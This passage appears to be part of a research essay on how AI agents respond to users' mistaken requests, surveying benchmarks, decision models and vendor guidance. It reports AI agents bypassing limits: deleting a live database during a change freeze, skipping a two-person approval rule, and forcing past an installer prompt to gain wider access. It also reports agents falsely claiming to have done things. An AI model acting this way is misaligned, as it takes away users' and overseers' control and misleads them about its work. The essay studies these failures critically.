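A person may know exactly what a robot can do but underestimate its ability to plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions allow for such beliefs, but their algorithm assumes that she expects the robot to plan perfectly. A version in their appendix also considers policies that are slightly worse than optimal. This lengthens the lists of possible goal and forbidden states, which would probably lead to more questions. That version doesn't cover a person who thinks the robot makes a particular kind of mistake, such as looking only a few steps ahead.

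Such a person might add small rewards along the way to guide the robot. Suppose the office manager gives it 10 points for reaching the archive, where the task ends, and 1 point for every step it spends in the hallway outside. She thinks the hallway points will draw it close enough to notice the archive. If points count for 5% less with each later step, a robot that plans perfectly can earn 20 points by staying in the hallway forever, but only 10.5 by going on to the archive.

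Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm would assume that she had foreseen this. In her model, the optimal policy never enters the archive, so the algorithm would list the archive among the places she might want the robot to avoid. The robot could visit the hallway without entering the archive, so it would find no conflict to ask about and would wait outside the room she wanted it to reach.

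## What current language-model agents do with mistaken requests

Inverse reward design and expectation alignment both need an explicit model of what a person had in mind, but current agents usually work without one. They read the request, look at the available files and tools, and start, so any allowance for the user's mistakes has to come from their training or the prompt.

### How coding agents respond

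Ruan and colleagues annotated 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents that had been given no special prompting. Of these, 47 began with a flawed instruction that would not have finished the job if followed literally. In 19 of the 47, following the instruction could not have met the real requirements at all, and in the other 28 it would have done part of the work.

Agents followed the wording anyway in 22 of the 47 cases. In another 16, they asked a question but stayed within the user's framing. In the missing-package example, this would mean asking which version to reinstall. The agent recognised the gap between the instruction and the real problem and acted on it in only 9 cases (19.1%).

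The 19.1% rate comes from only 47 flawed instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. Finding 47 flawed instructions in 100 probably overstates how common they are in coding sessions generally, because Ruan and colleagues sampled only conversations with more than eight turns, and sessions that go smoothly tend to end sooner. They also don't separate the agents' responses by type of flaw. Twenty-four of the 47 instructions only left something out, so the 19.1% doesn't show how agents handle instructions that are wrong.

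### A benchmark of mistaken requests

BASIS tests mistaken beliefs more directly. It contains 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about teaching and 70 about culture. Each began as an item from an existing benchmark, which supplied the true situation and a profile of the user. A language model then invented a false belief this user might hold, the observations she would have made, and a request that fits both. It also wrote ten turns in which she acts on her belief and sees what happens.

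In one case about culture, a Western home cook who wants to make Chinese hot pot thinks sesame paste works like a stock cube and asks for help dissolving it in a large pot of boiling water. InternLM, an openly available model, suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce and suggested other ways to make the broth.

A model taking the test receives the request, what the user has seen and, in some versions, the first five or ten turns, but not the true situation. Ruan and colleagues separately score whether the model identifies the user's belief, identifies the relevant parts of her profile, and solves the real problem. A language model turned the correct answers for each case into a checklist of yes-or-no items, and another model, Qwen3.8-27B, marked the responses. A score is the percentage of items that a response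 covers.

Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of asking. In one, they requested the belief, the profile and the solution in separate calls, so the call for a solution simply asked the model to help. In the other, a single prompt told the model to infer the belief and profile and use them in its solution. The table gives each model's solution score, averaged over the four domains:

| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the belief first | Told to infer, with ten turns of history |
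|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The prompt raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by about 13 points, the largest gain. This model could already infer users' beliefs fairly well when asked about them separately. On the software cases, it scored 57 for identifying the belief and 24 for the solution. The two checklists may not be equally hard, but the improvement suggests that the model had some idea of what the user believed but made little use of it when asked only to help.

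The prompt didn't always work. Claude Sonnet 5's score on the preference cases fell from 31.9 to 27.5, and Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 9 on the software cases. Qwen3.5-9B identified the beliefs in those cases moderately well, so it may have been unable to fix the bugs.

Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gains. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7, each less than two points above its score with a plain request for help. In another test, Ruan and colleagues gave models the correct belief and profile, only one of the two, or a belief and profile from another case chosen at random. Correct information generally improved the solutions, while information from the wrong case lowered every model's average score. The content of the belief therefore matters, not just the reminder to think about the user.

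Part of the improvement may instead come from the prompt hinting that the user's beliefs are wrong by drawing attention to them. Every request in BASIS rests on a false belief, so a model that assumed every user was mistaken would not score any lower for it. BASIS has no matching cases in which the user is right, so it does not measure how often the same prompt would lead an agent to "correct" a sound request.

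Conversation history helped much more than the prompt did, but it also contains evidence about the problem. When the cook heats and stirs the paste for several turns without success, the failed attempts are evidence about sesame paste as well as about the cook. Ruan and colleagues didn't combine the plain request for help with any history, so the prompt may add less once a conversation is under way.

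Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,522 further cases raised its solution scores by 3 to 6 points without history and by 8 to 11 points with ten turns of history. The training rewarded the model for inferring the belief and profile as well as for solving the problem. On culture cases with ten turns, its score rose from 24.8 to 33.8 even though none of the training cases came from that domain, so it seems to have learned more than facts about particular subjects.

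Ruan and colleagues give a software example of the change they hoped training would produce. A developer thought a database command was failing because it misread relative file paths to security certificates, and asked for absolute paths. The untrained model recommended switching to absolute paths. The trained model found that the certificate settings never reached the database program, so changing the paths wouldn't help. The researchers chose this example from five runs for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

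All of these results come from simulated users. Human raters gave the cases an average of about 4.3 out of 5 for plausibility and consistency, but real users may leave fewer clues to their beliefs than simulated ones, because a model wrote every simulated action to express those beliefs. The main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the six models tested, so it graded its own answers. People who checked 300 of its judgments agreed with 83 to 87% of them. The false beliefs are about things like sesame paste and certificates, not about what the AI can do.

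### Confident bad advice

To measure how a user's mistake affects an agent's performance, researchers need the same task with and without the mistake. *XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) takes tasks from six existing benchmarks and adds a plausible but wrong suggestion to each, such as a claim that the fault lies in a particular settings file. Programmers call this kind of mistake an XY problem, in which someone needs Y, decides that X is the way to get it, and asks about X. The suggestions are opinions rather than orders, and the original task stays in the prompt, so an agent can always ignore the advice and solve the task.

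Performance fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest relative drop, 46.7%, falling from 67.4% to 36.0% of a set of command-line tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant model, and fell from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because on these tasks each Gemini model received bad advice that it had written itself, which may have been especially likely to mislead it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for Claude and GPT-5.5.

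In one experiment on software bugs, Wu and colleagues told agents always to follow the wrong suggestion. The agents still solved 50 to 61% of the tasks because they could run tests and correct themselves when the suggestion failed. In the main experiment, agents that followed bad advice seldom cited the user's authority. In 54 to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, they accepted the suggestion as fact without evaluating it.

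In customer-service conversations, the problem was often that agents noticed a customer's mistake but didn't mention it. For example, a simulated customer might insist that upgrading to business class would solve a problem when it wouldn't. In their private reasoning, the agents recognised the mistake or the relevant rule in about 92% of conversations, but in 23 to 34% of those, the three Gemini models never told the customer.

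A general warning about XY problems reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop from 26.5% to 7.3% in the customer-service conversations, but only from 10.5% to 9.3% on the software bugs. In the software tasks, an agent that knows users can be wrong still has to find out whether the current user is wrong.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising a good answer and giving one. The benchmark includes 1,741 real questions from Stack Overflow and related technical help sites. For example, someone might ask how to use regular expressions, which match patterns in text, to read XML, a format with nested tags. Regular expressions easily fail on nested data, so a program designed for reading XML would work better.

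On the Stack Overflow questions, five models answered the literal question in 75 to 86% of their replies and offered a solution to the underlying problem in 59 to 71%. They identified the misconception in 47 to 60% of replies, while about 80% of the human answers did. Yet when given a literal answer and a better one side by side, the models picked the better one 71 to 84% of the time. Telling the models the user's real goal made them emphasize it more, but most still fell short of the human answers.

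The comparison with people is biased in their favor because Yerukola and colleagues selected discussions in which someone had already mentioned an XY problem, and they inferred the user's real goal from the human answers. Those answers were therefore likely to score well. Most of the users had chosen an unsuitable method or lacked a relevant concept, and only about 10 to 16% had a false belief about how something works.

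### When the wording cannot be carried out

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the point where an agent could notice that a request is faulty. They ran agents in simulated offices, websites and code repositories, paused each run just before a critical decision, and asked twelve models what they would do next. A judge model then assessed whether the chosen action fitted what the agent had been told and seen.

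One group of tasks contains ambiguous, incomplete or misleading instructions, including some with a plausible wrong diagnosis, and the fault becomes clear only once the agent has started work. Another contains goals that sound reasonable but can't be reached, such as filling in a field that the page doesn't have. The table shows how often some of the models took an action with no basis in the situation:

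| Model | Faulty instructions | Unreachable goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 61% |

All four had more trouble with unreachable goals. A typical error was assuming that a missing button existed and trying to click it. These goals are impossible because of the website, not the agent's abilities. But a user who overestimates an agent also asks for impossible steps, and an agent that invents a button might well respond by inventing a result.

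The rates are a poor guide to current agents because these models are now well over a year old and the judge agreed with human ratings on only about 76% of a 160-case sample. The rates also do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues selected situations in which agents had already made errors.

### A misdirected request in a longer job

Newer and stronger agents seem to handle a misdirected request better when they have to investigate anyway. The evidence comes from *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on the work of forward-deployed engineers, whom a technology company sends to work inside a customer's organisation. Its 95 tasks come from 20 scenarios that industry experts adapted from real projects.

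In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants a success story about AI for a board meeting. He asks for a daily summary email and a chat box for questions about the wells, and says the system for recording downtime is outside the project. But that system is the real problem, because it sometimes wrongly attributes downtime to the contractor, which leads to disputes and delays the company's monthly credit. An agent could deliver exactly what he asked for without reducing these disputes or delays.

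The agent can read the customer's documents and data, change its software and send messages to scripted members of staff. The score compares the improvement in the customer's own business measure with what an expert's solution achieves. Leaving the system alone scores 0 and matching the expert scores 1, less a charge for taking up people's time. To find out what makes the work difficult, Yang and colleagues gave agents four versions of the instruction on 20 tasks:

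| What the instruction contains | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real problem and all the rules | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The real problem only | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| A vague request in the right direction | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| The customer's original request, which may be misdirected | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

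Withholding the rules and constraints lowered the scores of the first three models, which did best overall, by an average of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). Making the request vague and then misdirected lowered them by only another 0.04 in total (−0.03 to 0.14). Yang and colleagues concluded that, contrary to their expectation, a wrong definition of the problem wasn't the main obstacle for these models. Part of the 0.28 drop came from penalties for asking questions. The agents asked staff more questions when they had to find the rules themselves, and they didn't know that questions lowered their scores.

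This looks very different from the low scores in BASIS, most likely because the agent has more evidence. A model that gets just the cook's request has only its general knowledge to check the cook's belief against, whereas an agent at the drilling company can check what the vice president says against the company's records and staff. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to look for unstated rules also finds out what the customer needs. BASIS scores rise with longer histories, which fits this explanation.

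The two benchmarks also measure different things. The 0.04 is the extra harm a poor request does when the job is already difficult, while the 13 points in BASIS are the benefit of a prompt. BASIS doesn't include versions of its cases with a correct request, so it has no figure comparable to the 0.04. The 0.04 may also understate the harm a misdirected request can do, because the customer's original request is not always misdirected. In three of the 20 scenarios, it was also identical to the vague one.

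Access to evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in XYEval also had tools and their scores still fell considerably. Their instructions were complete apart from the bad advice, so they had less reason to investigate before accepting it. They were also older. GPT-5.5 was tested in both XYEval and FDE-Gym. Its scores fell by 16 to 24% on every XYEval benchmark, and from 0.15 to 0.06 in FDE-Gym when the request was unclear. An agent's skill and its reasons to investigate may both affect how it handles mistaken requests, but nobody has varied the two separately on the same tasks.

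### Reading too much into an instruction

An agent can also infer things that the user's words don't support. Yang and colleagues guard against excessive suspicion by including some tasks in which the customer's request is correct and complete, so an agent does best by carrying it out. They don't report results for these tasks separately.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn when to stop inferring details that a speaker leaves out. The models built structures from coloured blocks on instructions from two speakers. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks" straight after an instruction about blue ones. Most people would use blue again. Filling the gap this way was always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but wrong for 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. Nobody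 told the models about this difference, but they saw the intended structure after each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.5 drew the usual inference from 92.4% of incomplete instructions with each speaker, Pia and Lisa. GPT-5.1 did so 98% of the time with Pia and 79% with Lisa, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8% and 70%. Drawing the inference with Lisa isn't necessarily a mistake, since "the same colour as before" may still be the best guess if the builder has to make one. But a builder who has noticed the pattern should at least be less confident. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.28 lower and Claude's only 0.1 lower.

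In a second experiment the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If $p$ is the probability that the usual inference is right, asking is better when

$$10 - 5 > 10p - 10(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is below 0.75. With Pia, $p$ is 1, so the builder should never ask. With Lisa it is one third, and guessing loses 3.3 points on average while asking gains 5. The ideal builder would learn to ask about all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's.

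None of the models was good at judging when to ask a question. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker, even though its confidence had differed more between the two than any other model's, and it built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, while Claude asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Gemini and Claude were more accurate, at 85.6% and 89.4% respectively, but many of their questions were unnecessary.

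The experiment was tightly controlled, and the models Bila and colleagues tested are now about a year old. Lisa's omissions also aren't false beliefs. But an agent interpreting unusual instructions faces the same kind of decision. If one user's "five at a time" turned out to be an outdated habit, the agent shouldn't conclude that the next user's is too.

### What agents know about themselves

An agent can recognise a user's false belief about its abilities only if it knows what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that models were overconfident before attempting single programming tasks, and it reports two further experiments on whether experience corrects this.

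In one experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, and could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the offers and began to make money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. All the models made approximately rational decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates remained too high. Sonnet 3.5 did better mainly because it became more cautious, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could do.

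In the other experiment, ten models estimated their chance of success after every step of a longer software task. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Models that reason before answering were no better at estimating their chances than models that don't.

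An agent like this is poorly suited to overrule a user's caution, because it could become more confident while its work was going wrong. Current models may judge their own abilities better, since the newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Claude models' estimates before single tasks had improved with each generation.

Agents can also be wrong about what they have already done. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that o3 had falsely claimed to have taken actions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' office tasks, an agent had to message two people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson. The click failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. In another task, a colleague asked how long some code repositories would be offline, and an agent running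 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up the answer "1-2 weeks".

Errors like these can create false beliefs about an agent's capabilities as well as hide them. If an assistant falsely tells a user that it ran her code, and she later asks an agent for something that depends on running code, that agent or a similar system may have caused her mistake.

BASIS, XYEval, XYBench and FDE-Gym don't directly test requests that rest on false beliefs about the agent. Their users are wrong about software, food, company systems or the best way to do something. Ruan and colleagues' method could be adapted by making the tested model's abilities part of the true situation, but the correct answers would differ between models, so the researchers would have to measure each new model's limits before marking its replies. They would also need matching cases in which the user knows the agent's limits and still wants to work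 in small batches, so that an agent couldn't score well by ignoring every such instruction.

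## Choosing between obeying, reinterpreting and asking

An agent that has estimated what a user wants still has to choose what to do. In the forty-tables calculation, the probability that the user wanted to check each batch was 0.32, so she probably wanted only the finished transcription. Stopping after each batch may still be better, because skipping the stops if she wanted them would hurt her more than stopping if she didn't.

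Suppose, with invented numbers, that she loses 2 from seven needless stops, 10 from missing checks she wanted, and 1 from answering a question. Let $p$ be the probability that she wants to check. Her average loss is then $2(1-p)$ if the agent obeys and $10p$ if it does everything at once. If the agent asks, her loss is 1 whether or not she wants to check, provided that she answers accurately and the agent does as she says.

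At 0.32, the average is 1.36 for obeying, 3.21 for a single run (using the unrounded probability) and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. Asking stays the best choice as long as $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. Below that range the agent should do everything at once, and above it the agent should just obey. If needless stops cost $a$, lost checks cost $b$ and a question costs $c$, asking is best when

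$$\frac{c}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{a}$$

The table changes one cost at a time:

| Change to the example | Needless stops | Lost checks | Question | Asking is best for $p$ in | Best choice at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.10–0.50 | Ask |
| She can easily check the finished tables later | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33–0.50 | Single run |
| The figures go straight into a published report | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01–0.50 | Ask |
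| Each stop lasts until she is back at her desk | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.10–0.88 | Ask |
| The question would interrupt a meeting | 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.15–0.25 | Obey |

With the original penalties for the two mistakes, the agent should never ask a question if asking carries a penalty above about 1.67. It should instead obey if $p$ is above one in six.

Publishing the figures lowers the bottom limit but doesn't change the top one, because she never loses a check when the agent obeys. But obeying isn't always the safe option. If she had told the agent to delete each scan after transcribing it because she thought it couldn't work with a full folder, following her instruction literally would be the irreversible mistake.

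Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay on how AI systems should share work with their users, express the same trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,M(\hat{y}_t) + \lambda C_t$$

$M$ is the harm done by a response $\hat{y}_t$ that doesn't suit the user, $C_t$ is the burden of finding out more, such as her impatience, and $\lambda$ sets how much $C_t$ matters relative to $M$. They leave $\lambda$ to the developer and accept that the right value may differ from user to user. They also acknowledge that $M$ is hard to measure.

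How easily a user can undo an agent's mistake depends on how the agent is set up, as well as on the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and found that people's ability to see, stop and undo an agent's actions depended heavily on how much it did between the points where they were involved. In one incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and he learned of it only afterwards. The incidents come from databases of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. But they suggest that an agent writing to a scratch folder can reasonably guess more often than the same agent writing to a live database.

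The calculation also assumes that the agent can transcribe all forty tables accurately. Models tend to overestimate their abilities, so the calculation should allow for the agent being wrong. Suppose a single run has a one in ten chance of losing rows, and that lost rows also count as a loss of 10. A user who agrees to drop the stops then faces an average loss of 1. This raises the average loss from asking to 1.68, so obeying, at 1.36, becomes the best choice.

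### Doing all the work but delivering it in batches

The agent could also transcribe all forty tables in one run and deliver them as eight files of five. A user who only wants the result loses almost nothing, say 0.2. A user who wants to check the tables still can, but if the agent misread a column heading in the first one, it may have repeated the error in the other thirty-nine. If that risk brings her average loss to 2, the expected loss at $p = 0.32$ is 0.78, which is less than the expected loss from asking. This option is the best of the four for any $p$ between about 0.02 and 0.44.

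If she wanted the stops to catch errors early, her loss might be closer to 6. The average then rises to 2.06, and the agent should ask after all. Delivering in batches also works only if nothing irreversible happens before she accepts the work. If the agent has to send each batch to a client and does all the work early, she can't hold a batch back.

Good timing can make a question less disruptive. The agent has to transcribe the first five tables whatever she wants, so it can do those, stop as requested, and ask whether she would still want the stops if it could do the other thirty-five just as accurately in one run. If seven needless stops count as a burden of 2, one counts as about 0.29, and she was expecting to hear from the agent at that point anyway. She will also have five finished tables by which to judge its accuracy.

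### When inferring preferences beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this choice in general terms. In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. At each step she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or accuracy. The robot doesn't know her weights, but can learn about them from her orders. They call the benefit of not simply obeying the *autonomy advantage*:

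$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - R(s, a_{\text{ordered}})\big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the value to her of action $a$ in state $s$. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The best possible robot keeps track of how probable each set of weights is and picks the action with the highest expected value. It can't do worse than the obedient robot on average, because the ordered action is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that it does better unless the person always orders the best action. The advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear, because their orders are less informative.

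These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

An agent transcribing tables would make the first error if it assumed that users care only about accuracy and speed, and that nobody prefers slower work. No weighting of those two goals would justify stopping between batches, so the agent would override the user the first time she asked it to stop. If its list of possible goals also included seeing each batch before the next one starts, the request would make sense.

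Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. They use a simpler robot that acts on whichever feature weights best explain the orders so far. If the size of the weights is limited, this robot always follows a person's first order when any weights could justify it. It can therefore obey during a trial period and check how often it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it wouldn't have followed nearly all of them, its list is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

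False capability beliefs don't fit this model well, because it treats a person's mistakes as random, and a user who thinks the agent drops rows makes the same mistake every time. If the agent's list includes a preference for stops, it will infer from twenty instructions that include stops that she likes them, and it may add stops to a job where she didn't ask for any. If the list doesn't include that preference, the test will detect a problem but won't show whether she is mistaken or wants to check. The agent will obey in either case, which matches Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

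### Arguments over departing from the wording

Despite that advice, agents can't avoid reinterpretation altogether. An assistant without web access can't carry out "look at this website" as worded, so it has to refuse, ask or find a substitute. Following an instruction literally can also defeat its purpose, as when the support-desk agent closes tickets without answering anyone. And when a user underestimates an agent that only follows instructions, it will never do more for her than she thinks it can. Milli and colleagues trace the idea of improving on literal obedience back to "Do What I Mean" software from 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended.

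Critics can reply that the agent may be wrong about what the user believes, which made a large difference in the tables example. A widely used model that is slightly wrong about its users would also repeat the error in many conversations. But obeying also relies on a guess, that the user would still want the step if she knew the facts. Comparing the average loss from each option accounts for both kinds of mistake, provided the probabilities are roughly right. Reinterpretation is therefore much easier to defend when the user has written "so you don't lose track" than when the agent's only evidence is the batch size.

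A step may look needless because it is a safeguard, which makes no difference most of the time. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug when it bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Their account doesn't link this to any inference about what people believed, but an agent that decided the rule rested on an outdated view of its abilities could do the same.

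This is a good reason to leave stops, backups and approvals in place, since they let someone intervene. It is a much weaker reason to keep "think step by step" in a prompt, because that instruction affects only how the agent does its own work. The agent's confidence in its abilities is also poor evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary, because the safeguard is there in case that confidence is misplaced.

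The user may be entitled to choose the method even if her reasons are bad. Someone who asks a decorator to use brushes because she wrongly thinks rollers leave marks should get brushes if she insists. But the decorator can still tell her that rollers would be fine, and most customers would want to know. Similarly, the user's right to choose is a reason not to override her silently, but an AI can still correct her. Sometimes a user hasn't really chosen a method, as when she copies "five at a time" from a colleague, although an agent often can't tell.

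The most worrying objection is that an agent could excuse whatever it was inclined to do by claiming that the user was mistaken. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it could always do this, because for any goal, some set of errors would make the user's instruction a failed attempt to reach it. One remedy is to require evidence of the false belief that is independent of the agent's preferred course, such as the date on a template. The agent can also tell the user what it has assumed, so that she can object.

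Both remedies depend on the agent reporting its reasons honestly. A reviewer could check this independently by looking for patterns in the agent's records. If the agent often concludes that users are mistaken when they ask for supervision, but rarely when they ask for speed, its inferences probably aren't based on the evidence.

### Different means and wider permissions

An agent that replaces one step with another changes the means, but if the new step needs access, money or authority that the user hasn't granted, the agent also expands its own permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to phone an archive about a missing page, and the agent can't make calls. If she already lets it send email for her, writing to the archive instead changes only the means. If it first has to find her password and log in, it is taking a new permission, even though its goal is the same.

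*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a misunderstanding in a university laboratory. An agent recommended installing a software tool, but the lead researcher decided against it and a second agent told the first to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The first agent offered some thoughts, and he replied "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent took this as approval and started installing the tool.

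When the installer paused for confirmation, the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried a command that needed administrator rights, all within twelve minutes. Each time something failed, it moved on to a more privileged step without checking that it had permission.

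This single incident can't establish what causes such behaviour. The agent had unrestricted command-line access, and its instructions were both to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. Still, the incident is relevant to reinterpretation because the agent read an ambiguous word in the way that allowed what it had already recommended. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software should enforce earlier refusals, and that an agent should need new authorisation each time it moves to a higher level of access.

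A user's mistaken belief alone does not seem to justify wider permissions. Suppose she gives an agent read-only access because she wrongly thinks it corrupts files when it saves them. The agent may be right that she would grant full access if she knew better, which is a good reason to tell her and request it. But she hasn't granted it yet, and restrictions would give her little control if the agent could ignore them whenever it disagreed with her reasons.

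An emergency is a harder case. Suppose the disk is about to fail, the user can't be reached, and the agent can save her tables only by copying them to a folder it isn't supposed to use. A human assistant would probably copy them and explain later. But the size of the loss and the lack of time to ask would justify this far more than any false belief behind her restriction. An overconfident agent might also treat too many situations as emergencies, so it is better for users or developers to decide in advance what it may do in an emergency.

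A false belief can more easily justify using *less* access than the agent has. A user may click "allow all" because she thinks the agent can only read her scans. Wang and colleagues count an agent as crossing a boundary when it acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. By that standard, her click doesn't authorise the agent to edit the originals, even though the software would let it.

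### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage that deals most directly with this, according to which a model that "follows instructions only literally" fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism.

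The model may therefore point out a consequence that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as her actual decision. According to Mowshowitz, it should also check with her when there is a new opportunity she might want, and try to satisfy every plausible reading of an ambiguous request. In the tables example, it would mention that it can do all forty at once. It could try to satisfy both readings by delivering the work in batches, unless she wanted to correct errors as they arose. The revised document also forbids the model from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

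The instruction may also have come from someone other than the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that developers direct an application within the limits OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the limits developers set. If a developer's standing prompt requires the model to stop after every five tables, it may still have to stop even if the user says she doesn't need it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow this chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result, because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

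Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude new constitution*, which introduced a revised constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, the company accepts that firm rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. But it argues that models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated, so Claude should generally work from broad principles and an understanding of the reasons behind them. It keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic was writing about its own guidance to Claude, but following users' requests literally has the same weakness, because users can't anticipate everything either.

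The two approaches could easily lead to the same behaviour with the forty tables. In OpenAI's procedure for such cases, the model raises the point and leaves the decision to the user. A model that works from principles is freer to judge that a question isn't worth asking, but it may be harder for users to predict. Neither approach, as described here, includes a threshold for how sure a model should be that a user is mistaken. Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's document, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do little to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

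### Correcting the belief

An agent can correct a user's false belief instead of working around it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed a way for a robot to find the smallest correction that would make its plan seem sensible to a person.

In their example, a robot called Fetch has to move a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a wasted step. Chakraborti and colleagues describe both the person's model and the robot's as lists of facts, such as what each action requires and what it changes. The robot looks for the corrected model $\widehat{M}$ that solves

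$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\; \big|\widehat{M} \,\triangle\, M^H\big| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

The first expression counts the facts that differ between the corrected model and the person's model, $M^H$. The condition requires that no plan in the corrected model has a lower cost than the robot's plan, $\pi^*$. For Fetch, one fact is enough, namely that it has to tuck in its arm before it can move.

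A short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Tucking also lowers Fetch's body, but the person doesn't know that. If she finds out that the robot must be lowered before it moves, she will think its plan is missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that still holds whatever further true facts she learns. Telling her every difference between the models would achieve this too, but it might give her a lot of irrelevant information.

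In the tables example, the agent could correct the user by telling her that it can transcribe all forty tables in one run without losing rows. Her choice to keep or drop the stops would then probably show what she wanted, so the agent wouldn't have to guess her goal first or ask about it separately.

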